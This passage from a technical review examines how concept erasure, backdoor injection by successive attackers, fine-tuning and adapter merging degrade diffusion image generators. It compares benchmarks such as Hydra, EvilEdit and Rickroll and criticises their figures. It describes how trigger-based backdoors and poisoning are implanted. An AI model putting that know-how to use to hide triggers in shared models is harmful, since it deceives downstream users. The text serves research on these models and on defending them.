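MACE uses closed-form edits as well as a separate adapter for each concept. The embeddings of other words in a prompt also carry information about a name. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first edits the attention weights so that the words accompanying an erased name produce the same keys and values as they would beside a generic word. It then trains each name's adapter to suppress attention to that name. Finally, it solves a least-squares problem for one matrix that gives each name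 roughly the output of its own adapter while preserving the outputs for other words.

The last step matters because averaging the adapters doesn't work well. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and averaged the adapters, the face recogniser identified only 32% of the celebrities they wanted to keep. Solving for a joint matrix raised this to 62%, although erasure became less complete. Concentrating the adapters' training on the later denoising steps raised it to 85%, compared with 94% for the unedited model. The early steps determine the broad outline of a face, which all people share, so changing them also damages images of the people meant to be kept.

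Lu and colleagues also trained the adapters on only the keys or only the values. For the same amount of erasure, neither version was clearly more disruptive. Five steps of value training erased the targets exactly as well as 50 steps of key training, and the recogniser identified almost the same share of the retained celebrities (80.45% with value training and 80.54% with key training). After 50 steps of value training, that share was 39%. The comparison at 50 steps seems to contradict the ConceptSplit experiment, in which training the keys was more disruptive, but it doesn't account for value training erasing faster.

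MACE's performance declines gradually as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could limit the erasure of thousands. But the number of edits predicts the damage poorly. In Li and colleagues' tests, using MACE to erase just three cartoon characters lowered the COCO CLIP score to 23.4, below the 24.8 measured after erasing 100 celebrities. Lu and colleagues designed and tuned the method for tasks such as celebrity erasure, which may explain the difference.

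EMCID edits the text encoder instead of the cross-attention matrices. For each concept, it first searches for a change to the encoder's internal output that makes the old prompt behave like the new one. This search uses both the denoising network's predictions and the text embeddings. EMCID then solves for new weights in up to 11 of the encoder's 12 layers. It uses statistics from a large set of captions instead of a short preserve list, so it protects the directions most common in ordinary language.

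On the task of correcting 140 names, EMCID lowered the CLIP score only from 26.62 to 26.24 and raised FID from 13.93 to 15.00, but the classifier's confidence in untouched ImageNet classes fell by 0.14. Most of this harm doesn't show up in the COCO averages for CLIP and FID. In tests that turned ImageNet classes into similar ones, confidence fell by 0.11 after 50 edits and 0.14 after 100, so the damage started early but grew slowly.

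EMCID also differs from UCE in how it chooses the new outputs and what it protects, so these results don't show that the text encoder is a safer place for edits in general. Editing more layers with EMCID made the changes more effective but harmed other concepts more. The harm from edits in different parts of the model can add up. When Xiong and colleagues made 50 edits with EMCID and then used UCE to erase nudity, the loss for untouched classes grew from 0.11 to 0.15.

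### Editing only the unused directions

UCE balances its preserve list against the edits, so the outputs for preserved words can still change. SPEED allows only weight changes in the null space of the preserved words, meaning the directions at right angles to all their embeddings. In the small example, "toy" is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the weights can change only along $(0.8, -0.6)$. Erasing "cat" within this limit gives the weights $(0, 1.75)$ again and leaves the output for "toy" exactly the same.

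Li and colleagues offer a proof that UCE, by contrast, always changes to some extent the words it is meant to preserve. Their stated assumptions don't quite guarantee this, because the formula leaves the preserved embeddings unchanged if they are at right angles to all the edited ones. Real embeddings usually aren't, so the conclusion should still hold in practice.

The rule runs into the limited number of directions. If embeddings have $d$ numbers and $C_0$ is the matrix of preserved embeddings, the number of free directions is

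$$d - \text{rank}(C_0C_0^T).$$

If the list of preserved words contained 768 independent words, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have no free direction left. Earlier null-space methods avoided this by also treating rarely used directions as free, which moved the preserved words slightly. A longer list could then protect them less well. UCE showed the opposite pattern, with the erasure of ten artists hardly affecting unlisted ones if at least 500 were preserved.

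SPEED shortens the list of words to preserve by calculating how far an unrestricted edit would move each one and dropping those that would move less than average. It then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining embeddings to protect the area around them. Finally, it keeps the outputs unchanged for the marker that starts every prompt and for the empty prompt that guidance uses, since both affect every image. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, these three steps together reduced the average FID between the original and edited models' images of four other artists' styles from 50.4 to 29.4. Most of the reduction came from dropping words and adding copies.

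In the celebrity test, SPEED's retained accuracy had fallen by only about one point after 50 erasures and by another three after 100. The COCO CLIP score barely changed, but the FID between the original and edited models' images rose from 30.0 after ten erasures to 45.0 after 100. Unlisted content was therefore still changing, much as LPIPS rose in the UCE test well before quality collapsed. The results up to 100 erasures don't show whether SPEED would eventually collapse in the same way.

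Other methods restrict which weights change. LocoEdit, a comparison method in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, edits only the layers and attention heads most responsible for a concept. *Empty SPACE* proposes sparse edits, which leave most individual weights unchanged, and finds that ordinary closed-form methods often fail to erase concepts from the larger SDXL. Neither restriction guarantees that other concepts are protected, because the embedding of an untargeted word still passes through every edited layer. That embedding normally has a nonzero value for every column of the weight matrix, so changing even a few weights can alter the layer's output for that word.

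A more radical option is to stop using one matrix for every word. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a mixture-of-experts module, a network that sends different inputs through different sub-networks, and trains it to remove the embeddings of erased concepts and leave neighbouring ones as they were. The paper tests the module on more than 2,000 concepts across several diffusion models and reports better scalability and precision than earlier methods. Such a module can treat two similar words differently without the large change a single matrix would need, so it avoids the limit in the small example. If it can erase 500 artists while preserving only 500 others and the model still draws COCO scenes normally, then UCE's collapse at that point comes from forcing all the edits through shared matrices, not from the number of concepts erased.

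## How separately injected concepts collide

Someone who makes all the edits to a model can at least balance them against each other. But open models usually pass between people who download a model, fine-tune it and upload the result, and the next user can't easily check what earlier ones changed. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang et al.) studies a model that several attackers alter in turn, each adding their own backdoors.

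### Conflicting images and overlapping attention

The first part of their explanation for the damage is that training pulls one word towards incompatible images. In the sunglasses backdoor, a prompt with the trigger has to produce a sandwich, while an almost identical prompt without it has to produce sunglasses. If training doesn't separate the two, ordinary prompts may start to produce sandwiches, or the trigger may stop working. Another attacker can then give the same word a second trigger and a third image.

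Concepts can also collide through attention. If the words for two concepts receive attention in the same region of the image, the model mixes their contributions there.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a schematic equation, but their benchmark doesn't estimate the equation's terms. It measures how often triggers work, how often ordinary prompts still produce the right thing, and how good the images are. It can show that some ways of injecting concepts ruin a model, but not that either kind of collision is the reason.

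Other researchers have measured overlapping attention in backdoored models. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the attention maps of 3,000 ordinary prompts with those of 3,000 prompts containing a trigger. In ordinary prompts, each word's map reflected its meaning. In triggered prompts, the other words' maps came to resemble the trigger's. But the attacker wants the trigger to override the rest of the prompt, so this overlap shows a backdoor working as intended. Chew et al. (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, did not find the effect in backdoors made by Textual Inversion, which learns an embedding for a new token and leaves the model's other weights unchanged.

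Ding and colleagues found noisy, similar maps for "dog" and "hat", which are still the best evidence of overlap for ordinary prompts in a model with hundreds of changes. Poisoned data had damaged that model, which had no injected backdoors.

### Eight attackers in a row

Wang and colleagues drew up 500 pairs of source and target concepts from LAION captions and divided them among eight attackers. Each attacker used the same method to fine-tune or edit the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the previous one had produced. The benchmark has runs with 50, 150, 250 and 500 pairs, so each attacker added about six to 62 pairs, depending on the run.

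The table gives results on LAION prompts for the smallest and largest runs. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's target. Both attack success and clean accuracy are measured with CLIP. Hydra is Wang and colleagues' backdoor method, and BAGM and VillanDiffusion are two others.

| Method | Attack success, 50 → 500 pairs | Clean accuracy, 50 → 500 pairs | FID, 50 → 500 pairs |
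|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.9% | 18.7 |
| EvilEdit | 75.2% → 19.3% | 56.2% → 18.6% | 40.1 → 80.9 |
| VillanDiffusion | 1.0% → 1.1% | 29.2% → 28.9% | 20.7 → 23.2 |
| BAGM | 62.2% → 60.3% | 74.7% → 55.8% | 21.1 → 21.6 |
| Nightshade | 82.2% → 90.8% | 80.8% → 56.7% | 22.1 → 21.6 |
| Rickroll | 73.6% → 62.2% | 90.1% → 79.2% | 21.4 → 22.5 |
| Hydra | 96.2% → 95.1% | 93.9% → 93.4% | 18.9 → 20.1 |

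Clean accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 93.4% with the same 500 pairs, so whether a model breaks down depends at least as much on how the concepts are injected as on how many there are.

VillanDiffusion's triggers almost never worked, yet clean accuracy had already fallen to 29.2% with 50 pairs and was about the same with 500. A model can evidently degrade without learning the new associations, and attempting ten times as many doesn't have to make it worse. Here, the training itself seems to have done the harm. Neither part of Wang and colleagues' explanation covers this well, because both describe conflicts between associations that the model has learned.

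EvilEdit is the only method whose results look like implosion. Clean accuracy and attack success both collapsed, and its FID of 80.9 is close to the 85.5 that UCE reached after erasing 1,000 artists. With Nightshade, accuracy fell by 24 points while FID barely changed, so the model was probably still producing realistic pictures, but more of them showed the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues call the broader pattern "implosion-like degradation", which is reasonable if it isn't taken to mean that all these models stopped producing realistic pictures.

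### Why EvilEdit breaks down and Rickroll lasts longer

The side effects of injecting one backdoor are a poor guide to the side effects of injecting many. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *EvilEdit* that a single edit with their method raised FID only from 16.16 to 16.29, compared with 17.11 for Rickroll. With 50 pairs, however, FID is 40.1 for EvilEdit and 21.4 for Rickroll.

EvilEdit uses a closed-form edit to give the trigger the same keys and values as the target. Its preserve list contains only the trigger's own words, such as "beautiful" and "cat" for the trigger "beautiful cat", to keep either word alone from setting off the backdoor. Only a general penalty for changing the weights protects other words. When Wang, Guo and colleagues set that penalty very low, a single backdoor ruined the model. They tested at most five backdoors together and warned that adding more would eventually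 make the model unusable.

This fits the results for UCE, which could erase 50 artists with little loss of quality when it had 950 others to preserve. EvilEdit had no comparable set of concepts to preserve. Its edits are also larger, since turning sunglasses into a sandwich is a bigger change than turning an artist's name into "art". When eight attackers edit the model in turn, there is also nothing to pull the weights back towards the original, because each attacker's penalty applies to changes from the model that attacker received.

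Rickroll changes only the text encoder. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, train a copy of the encoder to give triggered prompts the target's embedding. They also penalise the copy for embedding ordinary captions differently from the original, and weight this penalty ten times as heavily as the backdoor objective. This protects ordinary language in general, much as EMCID's caption statistics do.

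Struppek and colleagues tested up to 32 backdoors in one encoder. When the triggers replaced the whole prompt, embeddings of ordinary prompts moved further from the original encoder's as the number of backdoors rose, although FID slightly improved. When the triggers only added an attribute, such as a style, both measurements stayed about level. In the eight-attacker benchmark, Rickroll's clean accuracy stayed near 90% up to 250 pairs, then fell 11 points between 250 and 500. This late drop is more like UCE's than like the early decline in poisoned models.

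### What keeps Hydra stable

Hydra keeps the injected meanings apart from each other and from ordinary language, and it trains on clean examples alongside the altered ones. Wang and colleagues tested these two ideas separately with 50 pairs.

| Version | Attack success | Clean accuracy, CLIP | Clean accuracy, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 96.2% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Separated meanings only | 91.7% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
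| Joint training only | 81.7% | 25.0% | 45.3% |
| Neither | 75.8% | 41.7% | 74.0% |

According to the paper, removing both parts does the most harm to attack success and clean accuracy, but the table supports this only for attack success. Clean accuracy was lowest with joint training alone, so training on clean examples doesn't protect a model if the injected meanings are still entangled with ordinary ones. This is the paper's best support for the idea that collisions cause damage, because clean accuracy moved by 69 points when only the separation between meanings changed and the training method stayed the same.

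The last row is doubtful, though. Wang and colleagues say that all four versions used LAION, but the row's four published figures, including a human rating of attack success, are identical to Nightshade's results on COCO. Nightshade's clean accuracy on LAION was 80.8%. If that is the right baseline, separating the meanings without joint training raised clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 81.7%, and joint training without separation lowered it sharply. The two parts would then work only when combined. The 69-point comparison doesn't depend on this row.

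Hydra also worked on SDXL, with a clean accuracy of 90.1%, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This evidence is limited because the newer models were probably tested with only 50 pairs, as the Stable Diffusion 1.5 figures in the same comparison come from the 50-pair run. The paper also gives no results for the other methods on these models, so we don't know whether EvilEdit or Nightshade would have damaged them less than they damaged version 1.5.

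In another test, six attackers each used a different method to add eight or nine pairs. Clean accuracy was 93.1% when Hydra came last and 89.2% when it came first. The other five methods included VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit, which had each done serious harm with 50 pairs. Perhaps eight or nine pairs are too few to do much damage. But the test also covered only the concepts that Hydra altered, so the rest of the vocabulary could have been damaged more.

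### Weak points in the benchmark

Only one annotator rated each image, so we can't tell how often two people would disagree. The human and CLIP ratings mostly agree on LAION, but not on COCO. For BAGM with 500 pairs, the annotators accepted 77.2% of ordinary images and CLIP only 34.2%. So on COCO, it isn't clear whether BAGM seriously damaged the model.

EvilEdit's results are identical on LAION, COCO and ImageNet in all four runs, down to the second decimal place of FID. EvilEdit needs no training data, so the edited model could well be the same each time, but its scores should still differ between the datasets, as the undamaged model's do. Someone probably measured it once and copied the figures across, so its collapse counts as only one result.

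Other figures recur. BAGM and Nightshade have the same FIDs on LAION with 150 pairs (21.27) and with 500 (21.57), and VillanDiffusion has an FID of 23.19 with 500 pairs on all three datasets. These repetitions make small differences in the benchmark and the exact flatness of Nightshade's FID unreliable, but they don't explain the gap between 18.6% and 93.4%.

On ImageNet, Hydra's clean accuracy rose with the number of pairs, from 61.7% with 50 to 90.1% with 500. An appendix calls the variation in clean accuracy on ImageNet mild, which doesn't match a gain of 28 points. If larger runs also included more clean training images, that might account for the rise. Rickroll's clean accuracy stayed between 59% and 64%, and was slightly higher than Hydra's with 50 pairs.

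It is also unclear which concepts were used to measure clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues average attack success over the pairs assigned to each attacker and say they do the same for clean accuracy. This suggests that the ordinary prompts name the targeted concepts without their triggers, in which case the benchmark shows little about untouched concepts. Nightshade's results are also hard to interpret. The original version has no trigger, so one prompt can't usually produce both the attacker's target and the right object. Yet its attack success and clean accuracy add up to 163% with 50 pairs, so Wang and colleagues either gave it triggers or used different concepts for the two measurements.

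The biggest gap is that the results don't show whether it matters that the injections are separate, which is the question behind the benchmark. Every main run has eight attackers, and one attacker adding all 500 pairs in a single round might do as much damage, or more. An appendix tracks the first backdoor while the same method adds others. Attack success and clean accuracy both decline gradually, but the number of rounds and the number of concepts rise together there as well.

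Wang and colleagues cite two works besides Ding and colleagues' paper in connection with implosion, but neither fills the gap. *Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment* (2020) presents a general method for matching items such as words and image regions. The other, by Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), is about model collapse.

### Drift around a single backdoor

Research on single backdoors gives better evidence that an injection disturbs ordinary prompts. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) used Rickroll to give Stable Diffusion 1.4 a trigger that makes pictures black and white. Without the trigger, the altered model produced a colour picture for "a black and white photo of a cat", so the backdoor had damaged the model's existing concept of black and white.

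To measure this, they compared each prompt's embedding in the clean encoder, $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$, with its embedding in the altered one, $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$. The drift is

$$1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big),$$

which is zero if the embedding still points in the same direction. They used 120 prompts related to the target, such as "grayscale photo" with various subjects, and 120 neutral ones. The related prompts drifted 9.43 times as far on average. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that blurs pictures and 1.50 for one that adds a dog.

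The black-and-white backdoor also changed the images. Their match to the prompt fell significantly more for related prompts than for neutral ones, with losses of up to about a third. For the dog backdoor, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.83$). At the worst 5% of prompts, the CLIP score fell by 0.026 for dog-related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. These figures give little support to Chen and Zhu's argument that the dog backdoor still causes severe failures in a few cases.

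Their explanation is geometric. Let $\Delta f(x)$ be the change in a prompt's embedding and $x_0$ the target phrase. For a prompt that differs from the target by a small amount $\delta$,

$$\Delta f(x_0 + \delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the change varies as the wording varies. Rickroll's training pulls triggered prompts towards the target while trying to keep ordinary embeddings in place. Chen and Zhu argue that the target itself therefore moves little, but the space around it has to bend, which makes $J$ large. As this predicts, small changes in wording altered the shift more around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones. The variation was also concentrated in a few directions, so related prompts tended to move together.

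The usual tests can easily miss this kind of damage, because few COCO captions ask for black-and-white photographs. It is also very different from implosion, since unrelated prompts were barely affected. Hundreds of backdoors might distort so many neighbourhoods that most words would lie in at least one of them, but Chen and Zhu tested only one at a time. The small effect of the dog backdoor suggests that this would take very many objects, which may be why Rickroll held up with as many as 250 pairs.

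Chen and Zhu also made a black-and-white backdoor with Textual Inversion, which left the encoder's weights frozen. Related and neutral prompts then scored about the same as before, apart from a few outliers. The association was similar, but ordinary words now passed through unchanged weights. A test that injects 500 concepts this way would be a useful addition to the eight-attacker benchmark. If ordinary prompts kept working, the damage from other methods would have to come from changes to shared weights rather than from the number of concepts alone.

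## How repeated fine-tuning and merged adapters wear a model down

Most people change an image generator for ordinary reasons rather than to attack it. They teach it a new face or pet, combine adapters that others have shared, or remove an artist who has objected. Research on these uses can show whether separate changes do more harm than one joint change, which the eight-attacker benchmark couldn't. It also helps test whether implosion requires contradictory data, because a user who teaches a model ten new faces supplies accurate photos and gives each person a new name.

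### How small changes add up

After $n$ rounds of training, a weight matrix is

$$W_n = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the change from round $t$. Each round trains only on the current concept unless the developer adds something else, so nothing in it corrects harm to other concepts. How far the weights drift depends on the directions of the changes. If every change has length $\ell$ and any two have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, then

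$$\|W_n - W_0\| = \ell\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

Twelve changes of equal size move the weights 3.5 times as far as one change if they are at right angles to each other, 8.8 times as far if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and 12 times as far if they all point the same way.

Merging adds up separately trained adapters instead:

$$W' = W + \sum_i B_iA_i.$$

$A_i$ determines which inputs adapter $i$ responds to, and $B_i$ determines what the adapter adds to the output. Each adapter acts on every input, including those meant for the others.

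Suppose the output is a single number, and each of two adapters should add exactly 1 to it for its own concept. The first concept's embedding is $(1, 0)$ and the second's is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each adapter's $A$ equals its concept's embedding, and each $B$ is 1. After merging, the first concept gets 1 from its own adapter and 0.6 from the other, for a total of 1.6. The second also gets 1.6. If the second concept and its adapter used $(0, 1)$ instead, the adapters would be orthogonal, and each concept would get exactly 1.

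Orthogonal adapters don't interfere with each other's concepts, but they may still affect other concepts. For example, a word that none of the adapters target, with the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$, gets 1.76 from the overlapping adapters and 1.4 from the orthogonal ones.

### Teaching a model one face after another

In *Continual Diffusion*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023) taught Stable Diffusion ten celebrities one after another, then tested whether it could still draw all of them. They compared the generated faces with real photos using CLIP's image features. In the table, "distance" is the average gap between the generated and real images after the tenth celebrity, and "forgetting" is how much each celebrity's generated images changed after the model first learned that person. Lower is better for both.

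| Method | What it trains | Distance | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | Embedding of a new token | 2.98 | 0.00 |
| DreamBooth | All denoising weights | 9.01 | 8.25 |
| Custom Diffusion, in sequence | Keys and values | 7.72 | 7.08 |
| Custom Diffusion, merged | Keys and values | 8.89 | 6.78 |
| LoRA, in sequence | Adapters for keys and values | 5.57 | 3.96 |
| C-LoRA | Same, with a penalty on overlap | 2.04 | 0.32 |

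With DreamBooth and sequential Custom Diffusion (the method Kumari and colleagues used for the moongate), prompts for earlier celebrities produced almost the same face as prompts for the last one. Later training had overwritten the earlier faces, but the model could still draw a person, so this is closer to successful poisoning than to implosion.

Merging failed differently. Smith and colleagues trained each celebrity separately with Custom Diffusion, then solved for one set of weights that best fitted them all. On a shorter sequence of five celebrities, this gave a distance of 2.62, not much worse than C-LoRA's 1.65. With ten celebrities, the images had strong artefacts. Images of the first celebrity were still recognisable after six were merged, but began to deteriorate after the seventh. Merging worked better for waterfalls than for faces, which suggests that similar concepts are harder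 to merge.

Only Textual Inversion had no forgetting, because it leaves the model's existing weights unchanged. It captured the faces less accurately, but only C-LoRA had a lower distance in the table. When Smith and colleagues extended the sequence to 50 faces and waterfalls, even C-LoRA eventually did worse than Textual Inversion.

These experiments show that accurate data can cause severe forgetting, but they measure only the concepts that the model was taught. A model that draws the wrong celebrity may still draw a seashell correctly, so the experiments don't show that accurate data alone can cause implosion.

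### What merged adapters lose

The usual way to merge adapters is to take a weighted average. *Mix-of-Show* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this also weakens each concept. If the weights have to add up to 1, each of ten equally weighted adapters has a tenth of its original strength. Larger weights avoid this but let the adapters interfere more.

Merging adapters for just three people can stop a model from producing recognisable images of them. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers trained adapters for 12 people and merged each one with two others chosen at random. With ordinary LoRA adapters, a face recogniser identified the right person in 68.3% of images before merging and 9.8% afterwards. The merged models could still follow prompts, and the score for how well images matched their prompts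 rose from 0.613 to 0.682.

The paper's own method fixes each adapter's input directions in advance, choosing them at random from a shared set of orthogonal directions, so people who train adapters separately are unlikely to pick the same ones. The recogniser identified 74.0% of faces before merging and 74.5% afterwards.

Most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA, though, comes from the method's richer word embeddings rather than from orthogonality. These embeddings, taken from *Mix-of-Show*, store more of a person's identity in the words and less in the adapter. With them and ordinary averaging, recognition fell only from 72.8% to 70.6%, so with three people, orthogonality prevented a loss of about two percentage points. It seems to matter more as the number of people grows, but the evidence for this is a set of sample images.

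Gu and colleagues merge adapters by solving for weights that reproduce each adapter's output on its own inputs:

$$W = \arg\min_W \sum_i \|(W_0 + B_iA_i)X_i - WX_i\|^2,$$

where $X_i$ contains the inputs for concept $i$. This resembles the joint solution that MACE uses for erasure. It kept recognition at 71.7%, but merging three people took about 15 minutes. Training on all the concepts together would avoid the problem of merging, and Gu and colleagues note that the developers of Custom Diffusion got better results that way. However, it requires access to everyone's photos.

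### Erasing concepts one request at a time

Research on erasure gives much better evidence about untouched concepts. Erasure by fine-tuning contradicts what the model learned, because it trains the model to produce a generic person for a name such as "Brad Pitt". But one erasure request need not contradict another, and the developer isn't mixing correct and incorrect examples of the same concept.

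In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Stable Diffusion that could reliably draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object. They erased 12 styles one after another and, in a separate run, 12 objects. Their main method was Concept Ablation, which trains the model to respond to an unwanted concept as it does to a harmless substitute. The first erasure did little harm to other concepts. After a few more, the model was rapidly losing styles and objects they had not tried to erase, and after 12 it produced no meaningful images. In another test, erasing six celebrities was enough to make the model collapse.

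George, Murata and colleagues (2025) measured the decline in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. They erased ten varied concepts, including Pikachu, apples and Van Gogh's style, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in five different orders and averaged the results. A vision-language model judged whether each image showed the right concept. Each cell gives accuracy for unrelated concepts, then for concepts related to the erased ones. The original model's accuracy was 89%.

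| Method | After 1 erasure | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77% / 55% | 28% / 29% | 8% / 9% |
| MACE | 83% / 69% | 3% / 6% | 2% / 3% |
| Concept Ablation | 84% / 73% | 64% / 58% | 34% / 34% |
| Gradient projection | 85% / 68% | 78% / 69% | 71% / 61% |
| DUGE | 85% / 70% | 80% / 73% | 73% / 62% |
| LACU | 89% / 84% | 87% / 80% | 87% / 72% |

Unlike the other three methods, the first three have no special protection against repeated use. One of these, ESD-x, fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept.

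After one erasure, related concepts had degraded most, as expected from the overlap between embeddings. By the tenth erasure, the first three methods had degraded related and unrelated concepts equally badly. Poisoned models behave similarly as the number of attacks grows.

The settings George and colleagues chose may have made some of these baselines look more fragile than they are. UCE's accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 39% after a single erasure, although its developers found that one erasure did almost no harm.

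### Why joint changes do less harm

Lee and colleagues also erased the same concepts together instead of one at a time, going back to the original weights for each new request and training on all the targets so far. This model kept much more of its ability to draw other things, so the number of erased concepts can't explain why the sequential model collapsed.

After one request, the measured drift in the weights was similar for sequential and joint erasure. As more targets were added, the drift grew rapidly with sequential erasure but stayed nearly constant with joint erasure.

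Lee and colleagues tested whether sequential erasure causes more drift simply because it involves more training. They stopped each run once 99% of images generated for the target concepts no longer showed them. By the sixth concept, sequential and joint erasure had both used 2,100 training steps, but the sequential model's weights had drifted much further. The number of steps therefore can't fully explain the drift. The comparison covers only weights, so it doesn't directly show that joint erasure also preserves more when the number of steps is equal.

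Lee and colleagues do not establish the reason, but another of their findings suggests one. When they separately erased different concepts using the same substitute, the changes to the weights were highly correlated. If that also holds within a sequence, successive changes would mostly add up instead of partly cancelling, and the drift would be closer to 12 times a single change than to 3.5 times. Joint training would need to make the shared part of the change only once. The difficulty is that the first erasure in a sequence should already have made some of that shared change, leaving less for the next.

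Closed-form edits can also do more harm when made one after another than all at once. When SPEED, the null-space method, erased 100 celebrities at once, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 26.5 to 26.2 (scores in this section are multiplied by 100). In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used SPEED to erase 100 celebrities one at a time from the same version of Stable Diffusion, and the score fell to 22.1. Some of the difference could come from other settings, since the two groups ran the method separately. UCE scored about 13 whether the celebrities were erased together or one at a time.

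### A hundred requests

Wu and colleagues tested the longest of these erasure sequences and found that models can wear down in very different ways. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 100 celebrity erasures. FID compares the images with those of the original model, and the last column gives the share of images of 100 other celebrities in which a vision-language model could name the person.

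| Method | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 24.3 | 50.7 | 0.0% |
| Sculpting Memory | 25.3 | 47.5 | 0.3% |
| ESD | 22.0 | 61.5 | 12.9% |
| SPEED | 22.1 | 107.2 | 54.4% |
| Gradient projection | 14.2 | 303.9 | 0.0% |
| UCE | 13.2 | 241.4 | 0.0% |
| RECE | 16.3 | 616.5 | 0.0% |
| CEASE | 26.2 | 46.2 | 65.9% |

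Concept Ablation and Sculpting Memory (which trains only a changing selection of weights) both destroyed the model's knowledge of celebrities but left everyday scenes mostly intact. This is broad forgetting within one category, not implosion. SPEED, by contrast, kept most of the other celebrities, which were on its preserve list, but made everyday scenes much worse.

With gradient projection, UCE and RECE, the sample images for erased celebrities, other celebrities and everyday scenes were all black or noise. This resembles implosion in poisoned models but may have a different cause. After RECE erased 100 celebrities, the CLIP score on COCO captions was 16.28 in all three models tested, Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. Different models are unlikely to get the same score unless they all produce the same blank image, perhaps because their weights have grown so large that the calculations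 fail. A poisoned model usually still draws something, and its attention maps deteriorate gradually.

Wu and colleagues compared images and changes in the value matrices, but not attention maps for untouched words. Lee and colleagues found that erasing a style changes the keys and values of similar styles most. Altered keys could scatter attention as they do in poisoned models, but testing this would require plotting the maps.

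The number of erasures doesn't predict the damage well. Concept Ablation left Lee and colleagues' model unable to draw anything meaningful after 12 erasures, but in Wu and colleagues' test the model still had a CLIP score of 24.3 after 100. Wu and colleagues trained for only 100 steps per concept, whereas Lee and colleagues' runs with early stopping needed an average of 350. The model also matters. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, erasing 100 celebrities with UCE lowered the score for everyday scenes only from 26.3 to 26.1, partly because UCE erased less, leaving 47% of images of those celebrities still recognisable.

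### Is drift the cause, or only a symptom?

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to keep drift small. Let $L$ be the model's training error on the concepts it should keep, $\theta_0$ its original weights and $\theta$ its new ones. Ignoring higher-order terms, the error changes by at most

$$\|\nabla L\|\,\|\theta-\theta_0\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ and the curvature $H$ describe how the error varies around the original weights. Small drift therefore guarantees little harm, if the approximation holds. Large drift permits harm but doesn't guarantee it, because the weights might move in a direction that untouched concepts hardly use.

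The approximation is also least reliable far from the original weights, where it matters most. Lee and colleagues found that curvature was low near those weights and increased with distance. They tested random directions, while erasure moves the weights in specific directions that may be more harmful.

Damage can also appear suddenly even if drift is gradual. When Lee and colleagues moved the weights in small steps from the original model to one that had erased a concept, the concept stayed recognisable for much of the way. Then classifier accuracy dropped abruptly from nearly 100% to zero. If untouched concepts can vanish in the same way, a model could drift through many requests before anyone noticed. UCE's test with 1,000 artists fits this pattern, since the images had been changing long before their quality collapsed.

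Wu and colleagues examine drift in a word's output instead of in the weights as a whole. For one erasure with a one-token target, the change to a matrix has the form $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^T$, where $\beta_i$ determines which words the edit affects and $\alpha_i$ the direction in which it moves their outputs. The squared change for an untouched word with embedding $c$ is

$$\Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i c\Big\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}(\beta_i^Tc)(\alpha_i^T\alpha_j)(\beta_j^Tc).$$

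If 100 edits each move the word's output by 0.1, they move it by 10 in total when they all push in the same direction, but by only 1 when their directions are all at right angles to each other.

This quantity doesn't reliably predict image quality either. After edits for 100 celebrities, the measured change for everyday captions was slightly smaller with UCE than with CEASE, Wu and colleagues' own method, although UCE's images were far worse. (The graph in the paper shows the opposite because it doubles UCE's values.) One possible reason for the mismatch is that Wu and colleagues measured only the value matrices, while UCE also edits the keys.

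### Remedies and what they reveal

The simplest remedy is a penalty for changing the weights. In the experiment with ten faces, Smith and colleagues added a penalty called elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier concepts. It reduced Custom Diffusion's distance from 7.72 to 4.64. Their C-LoRA method instead penalises a new adapter for changing the same entries of a matrix as earlier ones did:

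$$\Big\|\,\Big|\sum_{i<t}B_iA_i\Big| \odot B_tA_t\Big\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Without this penalty, C-LoRA's distance rose from 2.04 to 5.12, so most of its advantage came from reducing overlap.

Penalties used for erasure often measure change from the previous model, so drift can still accumulate, as with EvilEdit's penalty in the eight-attacker benchmark. *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025) introduced DUGE, which is also designed to keep each new model close to the previous one. After ten erasures in George and colleagues' test, the model edited with DUGE still drew 73% of unrelated concepts correctly, but only 74% of the erasures worked, compared with 90% for Concept Ablation.

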